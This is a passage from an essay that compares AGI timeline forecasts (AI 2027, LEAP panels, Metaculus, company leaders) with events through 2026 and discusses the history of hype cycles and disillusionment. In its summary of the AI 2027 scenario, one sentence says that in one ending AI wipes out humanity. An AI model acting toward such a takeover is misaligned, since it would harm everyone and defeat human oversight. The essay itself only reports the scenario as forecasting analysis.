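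Mowshowitz thinks a SAR is a little less likely than not to arrive in 2027. Assuming no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) draws on a wider group. It includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. They estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, meaning a commercially available system that

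- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does happen, experts gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2047.

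The year 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance of no AGI this century. Combining the two answers gives about 40% by 2050 and an even chance only around 2057. But the question is about what panelists will agree on, and a system could meet the definition for years before half of them admitted it. (A footnote sets a higher bar, beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, so it is unclear which bar they had in mind.)

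Panelists also rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that its effect will be at least comparable to that of agriculture, which is roughly the definition of transformative AI. This seems high compared with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. One possible reason is that the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. Some panelists may also expect AI to transform society without meeting the AGI definition.

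As of February 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools hundreds of people's forecasts, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. It has since moved much closer, although forecasters pushed it back by two years over the most recent year. Metaculus's definition of AGI requires general robotic abilities, which makes it too demanding for a question about mental work. But it doesn't require a system to complete long projects or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

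The survey by Katja Grace and colleagues is the largest of these, but it dates from 2023. Its median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, with a 25% chance by the early 2030s. Yet the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These answers contradict each other, because a machine that can do every task can also do that job.

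Company leaders give earlier dates. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects several predictions from early 2026. It gets the median of the Grace survey wrong, so its other figures should be treated with some caution. Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2026, and Dario Amodei thought it possible by 2027. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks between February and August 2027. Demis Hassabis gave about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Google's leaders have since become more bullish but have not named a date. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that self-improvement would speed up development further over the next twelve months.

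Sceptics are harder to score because few of them give a date. Andrej Karpathy, who estimates a decade, is an exception. The Independent reported that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI forecasts, called the *AI 2027* narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", but that remark does not include a date for AGI.

### The chance of arrival by 2029

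The simplest way to turn a median into a chance of arrival within the window is to assume that the event is equally likely in every year, provided it hasn't happened yet. If the median is m years away, the chance of arrival within t years is

1 − (1/2)^(t/m).

The LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050 is 24 years away. Over three years, the formula gives 1 − (1/2)^(3/24), or about 8%.

But the experts evidently think the yearly chance of AGI is lower in the next few years than later on. If it were constant, a median of 2050 would imply a 25% chance by 2036, whereas the experts gave 2039 as their 25% date. A curve with a rising yearly chance fits all three of their dates almost exactly and gives a 3.5% chance of AGI within three years, or a little under 3% after allowing for the chance of no AGI this century.

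For other forecasters, assuming a constant yearly chance understates the near-term probability. In an Astral Codex Ten post on his AI opinions, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A constant yearly chance with the same median would give only 15% to 20% by 2027. He thinks current methods might get there soon, but that the wait could be long if they don't.

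A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. If a fifth of a panel gives AGI a 50% chance within three years and everyone else gives it none, the average forecast is 10% but the median is zero. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), LEAP's first report, attributed about half the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

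| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Chance by December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | Over 50% |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2030 | Roughly 35% to 40%, calculated |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | About a third, calculated |
| Metaculus | AGI, including robotics | 2033 | About 25%, stated |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Every task, including physical ones | 2047 | About 8%, calculated |
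| LEAP experts | AGI that most panelists recognise | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | 3% to 8%, calculated |

The rows describe different milestones, and only the first reflects evidence from this autumn. The LEAP panel answered before METR's study and before AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Its members would probably give earlier dates today, but nobody can say how much earlier until they answer again.

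### How the AI 2027 dates moved

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about how AI might overtake people, which Alexander summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). In the story, AI agents gradually improve through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes human level around mid-year. Superintelligence follows by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race each other. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

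The project drew attention partly because of Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Alexander judged it mostly right, but he was not a neutral judge because he helped write the sequel. Among its errors, the forecast predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't happen, and it put American limits on chip exports about a year and a half too late.

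*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists both lead forecasters' median dates for AGI, defined as TED-AI. The table adds their later updates.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
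| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The group's November range of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 puts their medians around the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo first moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 two months before publication. Lifland and a colleague had estimated when AI would master a set of research benchmarks, then added time for the parts of real research that the benchmarks leave out. Kokotajlo found this convincing, and said a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had probably shaped his intuitions too.

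Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025. Lifland did so after correcting errors in the timelines model and taking account of METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. In November, he moved his forecast again because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Time passing without AGI also pushes a median later, but by no more than a year per year if the yearly chance is constant, and Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years in twelve months.

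In April 2026 they reversed course. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to METR's revised time horizons and to new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, which is about a third of the roughly eighteen-month shift in his median for the Automated Coder.

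The November move is based mainly on METR's study. METR credited AI with four-fifths of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's pace, or about 0.7, so AI alone would multiply the pace by about 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, there was less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. If the measurement is right, forecasters should change their forecasts a lot. Tadepalli estimates AI's share at about 44%, which would reduce the multiplier to 1.4 and make the result much less surprising.

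### Too much weight on one report

Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks most of them should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR published its study, which could mean that he overreacted or that he updated too late.

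His record gives some evidence about which is more likely. If a forecaster weighs evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too little, while frequent reversals suggest overreaction. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. In 2022 he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, so he reacted too slowly for years. Since April 2025 his dates have moved later and then earlier again, which looks more like overreaction, but two changes of direction are too few to establish a habit.

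Events have followed the scenario more closely than the swings in its authors' dates suggest. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February they judged events to have moved at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. By summer they had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

A critic of that first grade, in an exchange on Second Thoughts, objected that it depended mostly on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is a fair answer about commercial demand, but the best evidence about research is METR's study, from which the authors estimate that AI's effect on the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. If the 80% is too high, that lead is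 smaller.

### Eighteen months of results

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with events since early 2025. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen.

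Todd, a LEAP panelist, includes his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

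Forecasters did no better on time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring, LEAP's experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of just over three hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, two months later. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts came closer. Murphy and colleagues found that they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.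 If the chance is the same each year, that implies only about 7% by September 2026. LEAP's median forecast gives AGI by 2029 a similar chance, 8%. One such case doesn't refute these forecasts, but it does show that an 8% chance shouldn't be treated as zero.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted AI's advances in mathematics. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

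These misses are not fully independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many forecasters, including him, predicted a rate between the old and new ones, but the new rate continued. That mistake would lead them to underestimate progress in mathematics, coding and time horizons alike.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Todd's evidence shows that they underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but not how quickly it would change the economy.

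### The predictions that failed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. By September it had graded five prominent predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. In the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei that AI would write 90% of code.

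Todd and the Ledger can both be right about the last of these predictions. In March 2025 Amodei said it would come true within three to six months, and it did not. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Observer reports. The prediction therefore took about ten months to come true at Anthropic, and longer elsewhere. The Ledger counts it as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly early. Todd's method is more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare, because a prediction that comes true a few months late still describes the world they will live in. An investor who needs the revenue by a certain quarter may prefer the Ledger's method.

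Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the Ledger picks the most prominent ones. Also, until AGI arrives, every AGI prediction whose date has passed is a miss, while a prediction of 2060 can't yet be shown wrong. The AGI predictions settled so far would therefore all be misses even if AGI were going to arrive next month.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

The company prediction that people can score most precisely is Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen along the way in his late-2025 essay for Redwood Research. He compressed the *AI 2027* timeline so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027, which gave a series of checkpoints:

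| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | Company engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does the engineering | Virtually all |

He estimated that a model's horizon on engineering tasks inside a company is about half its horizon on METR's tasks. By that estimate, GPT-6 Astra's September horizon of a work week becomes about 20 hours, which is past the March checkpoint but well short of June's. OpenAI's figures for October imply a horizon of only about two hours on real research tasks, which is short of even the March checkpoint, though these figures cover more than engineering.

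The speed column is harder to judge. If Anthropic's staff really are 12 times as productive, the company is ahead of schedule. Greenblatt's own estimate for the spring, on a broader measure, was 1.55, which is somewhat behind schedule. The task lengths are better evidence because they don't depend on people's impressions of their own work, and by that measure AI progress is behind schedule.

Greenblatt, by contrast, underestimated progress. He expected the best model to reach a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached it in the spring. He later wrote in the essay on massive software tasks that he had expected AI's horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but that it seems to be about twenty times as long.

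As of December 2026, AI passes none of his three tests for powerful AI, and the prediction's deadline is the start of July 2027. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive estimate is a SAR in February, which would pass the test on AI research in time, but the tests on scientific and office work need a system closer to a TED-AI. Greenblatt wrote that he would have given powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 15% chance even if progress had matched the checkpoints through June 2026. It didn't, so the prediction will probably fail. Powerful AI may still arrive only a year or two late, rather than the decades late that many people expected.

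Anthropic's score also depends on which of its statements is judged. The words "we expect" come from a blog post. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also wrote that such AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. That claim is firmer but allows more time, and its deadline is within weeks of the strict deadline for the two-to-three-year window.

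### Incentives, and what nobody has scored

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps company leaders raise money and hire. They are also self-selected, since people who doubt that AGI is possible rarely start companies to build it. 80,000 Hours accepts both points but still gives the leaders' forecasts some weight, because they see the next models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

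Incentives can't fully explain the leaders' predictions, because Musk and Hassabis both run AI laboratories and their dates are about four years apart. It is reasonable to adjust the dates for the leaders' past accuracy. Todd's rule does this by multiplying the predicted wait by one to three. Anthropic's two years from March 2025 would become two to six, or early 2027 to early 2031. But Todd derived the rule from predictions over much shorter periods, and nobody knows whether it holds for one that depends on AI research automating itself.

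Forecasters outside the companies also have motives. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, which looks more urgent if transformative AI is expected soon. This is no reason to dismiss their forecasts, especially since in 2025 they publicly changed their forecasts to later dates, even though that weakened their case for a pause.

The more serious difficulty is that forecasters have no track record on the milestones that matter because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no AGI forecasts have resolved yet. Forecasters have been scored on predictions about benchmarks, revenue and theorems, but someone who predicts those well may understand the trend and still not know how far along it a SAR is. In the past eighteen months, AI has reached milestones in mathematics decades ahead of forecasts, while the economy has gone on much as before.

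Several predictions will soon be due. Musk's date passes on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, so his forecast runs out in January 2027. Suleyman's runs out by August 2027. The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

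## How unmet expectations turn into disillusionment

The damage done by a missed prediction depends on who had put money behind it and what they conclude about the rest of the field. Probably nobody will cancel a data centre when Elon Musk's date for AGI passes, because he has missed dates before. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020, yet its share price rose more than eightfold that year. Other missed dates, however, have driven researchers out of whole fields.

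### Gaps, bubbles, winters and backlash

Six terms for what can follow a big promise often get mixed up:

- An expectation gap is the difference between what funders or the public had been led to expect by a date and what they got. Tesla's gap was a million cars, and its investors didn't mind.
- Disillusionment is a loss of belief in a technology, caused by an expectation gap, that changes what people fund or support. It needs a gap by definition, but it can stop at one product. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, spent $62 million on a project to have IBM's Watson advise doctors, then shelved it in 2016. Investment in AI as a whole kept growing.
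- An AI winter, a phrase from the 1980s, is a lasting fall in funding for and interest in AI research after a period of high expectations. A deep recession could cause one even if funders still believed in the technology.
- In a financial bubble, buyers push the price of an asset far above what its future income can justify, because they expect to sell it for even more, and then the price collapses. American house prices did this in the 2000s without anyone losing faith in houses.
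- A backlash is widespread opposition to a technology or to the people behind it. Genetically modified crops resisted insects and weedkillers as their makers had promised, but public hostility still led the European Union to stop approving new ones from 1998 to 2004.
- A hype cycle is the claimed pattern in which expectations overshoot, collapse and then recover to a realistic level. A technology that collapses for good has brought disillusionment without completing the cycle.

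A fall in AI share prices would be poor evidence of disillusionment with AI. The Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people using the internet kept rising.

### From promise to obligation

Since the 1990s, a group of sociologists has studied the effects that promises about technology have before anyone can know whether they are true. A new technology has no customers and few results, so its supporters have to raise money on expectations. Harro van Lente, a founder of this "sociology of expectations", described how accepting the money then commits them to what they promised.

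Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe this process as a promise–requirement cycle. It starts with a vague picture of a possible world. Funders and researchers turn the picture into specific functions that the technology must perform, and those requirements justify a budget and a protected space to work in. The results lead to new promises. Ideally, each cycle narrows the gap between promises and results, but some don't. In AI, "machines will do research" is a vague promise, while OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a requirement because people can check whether it has been met.

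Expectations sometimes grow for a while and then more or less suddenly lose their power to drive and coordinate people, a pattern Borup and Konrad call a hype–disappointment cycle. The loss can be sudden because the participants rely on each other. A chip maker builds a factory because cloud companies have ordered chips, and the cloud companies ordered them because AI companies have signed contracts for computing power. If one of them loses confidence, the others have a reason to reduce their commitments, even if their own opinion of the technology hasn't changed. Expectations may later grow again, in the same form or a new one, and a single field can go through several collapses.

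Animal-to-human transplants went through most of this process in about ten years. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed surgeons, researchers, regulators and patients about the hopes they once had. In the early 1990s, new genetic methods let researchers mark pig tissue with features of the human immune system, which seemed likely to prevent immediate rejection. A British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everybody would get a pig heart at the age of fifty. Drug companies invested heavily, partly because patients would need drugs to suppress their immune systems. The regulator's committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone was thinking about whole organs.

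Immediate rejection was only the first of several barriers. Many researchers left the field, and patients put their hopes in stem cells instead. Yet surgeons put a pig heart into a living patient in 2022 and a pig kidney into another in 2024, and American regulators cleared the first formal trials of pig kidneys in 2025, 29 years after the company's date. People who gave up in the 1990s had good evidence that the date was wrong but much weaker evidence that pig organ transplants could not work.

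Brown and Michael also noticed that the people who make the promises rarely suffer the consequences when those promises fail. An entrepreneur gains at once from a rising share price. Investors, patients and governments bear the loss years later, when the entrepreneur may already have moved to the next promising field. As a result, little restrains the size of the promises.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that people who do research are less certain about it than people who merely use or fund the results, because researchers see what goes wrong in the laboratory. This pattern fits AI poorly, since company leaders are close to the work and unusually confident. Todd's evidence suggests they also predicted recent capabilities better than most outsiders did. But Brown and Michael point out that the same person can be a cautious researcher and a confident fundraiser on the same day,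 so leaders' public statements may not match what they tell colleagues.

Disappointment doesn't always spread to the whole field. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the pattern of hype varied a lot. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected each other. An investor who loses faith in one AI company but still believes in AI can buy shares in a competitor, but she has no competitor to move to if the belief that fails is one all the companies share, such as that more computing power will soon produce AGI.

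Hydrogen fuel cells are an intermediate case. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde describe how hype got companies to stop waiting for each other to invest. Companies then competed to innovate, but also to make the biggest claims. The disappointment that followed affected some settings much more than others.

### What a miss does to a funder's belief

Even a rational funder can go from paying in full to paying nothing after a single miss. Suppose she thinks the world is equally likely to be fast, with a 70% chance that the promised AI arrives by a certain date, or slow, with a 5% chance. She then puts the overall chance of arrival at 37.5%, so she already thinks a miss is more likely than not.

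The date passes and the AI hasn't arrived. A miss had a 30% chance in the fast world and a 95% chance in the slow one, so by Bayes' rule her belief in the fast world becomes

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.15 / 0.625 = 24%.

An outcome she expected has cut her belief in the fast world by half.

Then somebody asks her to pay for a second period of the same length, with the same chances in each world. She now puts the chance of arrival at

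0.24 × 70% + 0.76 × 5% = 20.6%.

If success would pay an investor four times her money and failure would pay nothing, she needs at least a 25% chance of success to break even. Before the missed forecast, she expected a $100 million stake to return $150 million on average. Now she expects it to return $82 million, so she invests nothing, even though her estimate of the chance of arrival has fallen by less than half.

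A field with many funders would lose less funding. If their thresholds range evenly from 10% to 40%, about 92% of them pay before the miss and about 35% after it. But funders who take the same advice or watch each other tend to have similar thresholds and stop paying at about the same time.

By the same arithmetic, our funder's support could also recover quickly. She would pay again if her belief in the fast world rose from 24% to 31%, which would take only one piece of evidence 1.4 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. A good new model could easily be enough. After a second miss, her belief would fall to 9%, and she would then need evidence 4.5 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one.

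The example's biggest simplification is that it leaves out partial progress. A funder who has seen AI learn to do half of the promised work by the deadline has more evidence than the missed deadline alone, and she may reasonably conclude that she is in a fast world where progress is behind schedule.

### Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

The research company Gartner offers a more comforting account, in which a slump is a stage on the way to success. Its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the curve, known as the hype cycle, in 1995. It has five phases. An innovation trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, gets people talking. At the peak of inflated expectations, there is more hype than proof. In the trough of disillusionment, early adopters report poor performance and low returns. People then learn what the technology is good for on the slope of enlightenment, and it comes into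 wide use on the plateau of productivity.

Patience may not be enough for an investor in a slump, because most technologies don't go on to recover and reach wide adoption. Using Gartner's own placements of technologies on its hype cycle and some further data, The Economist found in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, despondency and wide adoption. It estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

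Together, those two figures imply that about half of the technologies enter the trough, since the fifth that fall in and recover are four-tenths of all that fall in. Three in ten fall in and stay there. The remaining half never enter the trough, and many of them simply come into use. On these numbers, a technology in the trough is slightly more likely to stay there than to recover.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed every chart of emerging technologies that Gartner published from 2000 to 2016. In a passage quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, he likewise concludes that the median technology doesn't obey the hype cycle. He says people think it does because their memories are biased toward the overhyped technologies that came back, which are the ones they still use. Gerard, a critic of the model, objects that Gartner didn't derive the model from empirical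 studies and that it takes no account of technologies that don't follow it. He also points out that supporters of failed technologies like the curve because it makes their success look inevitable.

Academics have also found problems with the model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies with its reports. They suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming that one leads to the next. All these tests are limited because Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement, so a technology that seems to break the pattern may only have been misplaced.

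Generative AI can be hard to place on the hype cycle. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* puts it past the peak and in the trough, while Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes research that found its popularity still growing. They could both be right, because popularity can grow while early adopters complain about returns, and a single curve of "expectations" can't show both trends. Gartner describes something similar in its latest chart for AI. Companies now worry less about what the models can do and more about reliability and return on investment, yet they are adopting AI agents faster.

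### When successes stop counting as AI

People can also become disappointed with AI while it is improving, because they stop counting what it has already achieved. Pamela McCorduck described this "AI effect" in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. Whenever a computer did something that had seemed to need intelligence, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people decided that chess had never needed much intelligence. Route planning, spam filters and speech recognition all began as AI research, but people now think of them as ordinary software.

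The expectation gap also widens when people discount what AI has already achieved. The promise stays the same, but people stop counting each success, until the field's record seems to consist of the things AI still can't do.

Still, the critics are sometimes right to lower their opinion of a test after a machine passes it. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was weaker evidence of general intelligence than people had expected. But people are mistaken when they lower their opinion of every test a machine passes, including ones they chose themselves.

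The Turing test may be an example. For decades it was the best-known test of machine intelligence, and Kurzweil expected a computer to pass it by the end of the 2020s. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Five minutes is a short test, but the result would have amazed people in 2015. In 2025 it was in the news for a few days.

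People who make the promises can also change the standard for meeting them. A few days after GPT-5 came out, Sam Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term", although OpenAI's charter is built around it. The remedy for both problems is to write down the test in advance, as Greenblatt did for Anthropic's "powerful AI".

### The slump of 2025

Investors in AI had already had a smaller scare a year earlier. In September 2024, a one-day fall in Nvidia's shares reduced its chief executive's wealth on paper by almost $10 billion. *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (Hiltzik, 2024) argued that companies had rushed into AI for fear of missing out and were now struggling to use it, and that chatbots still made things up after years of work. A week later OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model that reasons at length before it answers, and two years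 of faster progress followed.

The slump of August 2025 was more serious. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Altman said using it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. On the first day, the model seemed stupider than it was because of a breakdown in the mechanism that controlled when it reasoned. Users also protested at losing an older model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon brought it back. Many commentators concluded that progress had stalled.

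METR's measurements showed no stall. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half in April, and GPT-5's was a little over two and a quarter hours. That implies a doubling time of a little over six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend. People were disappointed largely because the name GPT-5 led them to compare it with GPT-4, when OpenAI had already released most of the improvement between the two in models such as o1 and o3.

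Then newspapers picked up *The GenAI Divide*, in which MIT's Project NANDA reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Altman had just told reporters that investors were overexcited. On 19 August, Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% and shares in Palantir, a data-analysis company, fell more than 9%.

The 95% figure was weak. It rested on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders at conferences and a review of about 300 public projects. Of the organisations, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use with a measurable effect. The 95% therefore included the 80% that had never run a pilot. Of those that had run one, a quarter succeeded, which is not obviously bad for new business software.

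General chatbots did better in the same report, where about 40% of organisations had deployed one. Staff at over 90% of the companies used personal AI accounts for work, and any time they saved would not have appeared as a return on a company project. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, which the report recommended. The report's explanation for the failures was more convincing than its headline. It attributed them to tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to the company, the same weakness Dwarkesh Patel had been complaining about since June.

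Some people changed their minds in autumn 2025, and *AI as Normal Technology* won new supporters, but funders hardly reacted. Anthropic raised $13 billion on 2 September, and three weeks later Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By the strict definition, there was an expectation gap and plenty of disappointment that year, but very little disillusionment among funders.

The mood changed again with the coding agents of late 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 in December. That month, Andrej Karpathy handed most of his coding to agents. Investors had worried around August 2025 that AI didn't work, but by early February 2026 they were selling shares in software companies because they feared that AI agents would replace the companies' products.

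The disappointment didn't last, partly because of timing. Only three and a half months passed between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, too little time for most funders to cut a budget, let alone for researchers to leave the field. In terms of the worked example, a funder who had fallen just below her threshold got the evidence she needed before her next decision. If the agents had arrived two years later, the disappointment might have lasted.

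But timing can't be the whole explanation, because investors were putting in more money before the agents arrived. Revenue probably mattered more to them than the reception of any one model. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August, the month of the slump. GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected AGI or something close to it, but the companies' own dates for that were still a year or more away. People disappointed with OpenAI could also switch to Claude or Gemini without giving up on AI, which fits what van Lente and colleagues found about expectations at different levels.

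Confidence in AI recovered because the models improved and some customers paid a great deal for them, but the complaint about returns remained. Most companies were still waiting to profit from AI, and the share reporting any effect on profit in McKinsey's surveys barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

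## Predictions and funding cuts in the 1960s and 1970s

The slump of 2025 was over in months, but the usual history of AI includes a much longer one half a century earlier. The field's founders predicted thinking machines within ten or twenty years, the machines didn't come, and governments cut funding. The link between the predictions and the cuts is weaker than that history suggests.

### What the founders promised

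The most famous prediction comes from an after-dinner speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* quotes them as saying that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music of real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes a broader claim from the speech, that in "a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

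Simon kept making such predictions. In 1960, he wrote that machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, according to the computing historian Thomas Haigh in *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. He expected them to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within ten years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

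The shortest deadline is also the most doubtful. Darrach (1970), a journalist, reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, and the date fits badly with his estimate of a generation three years earlier.

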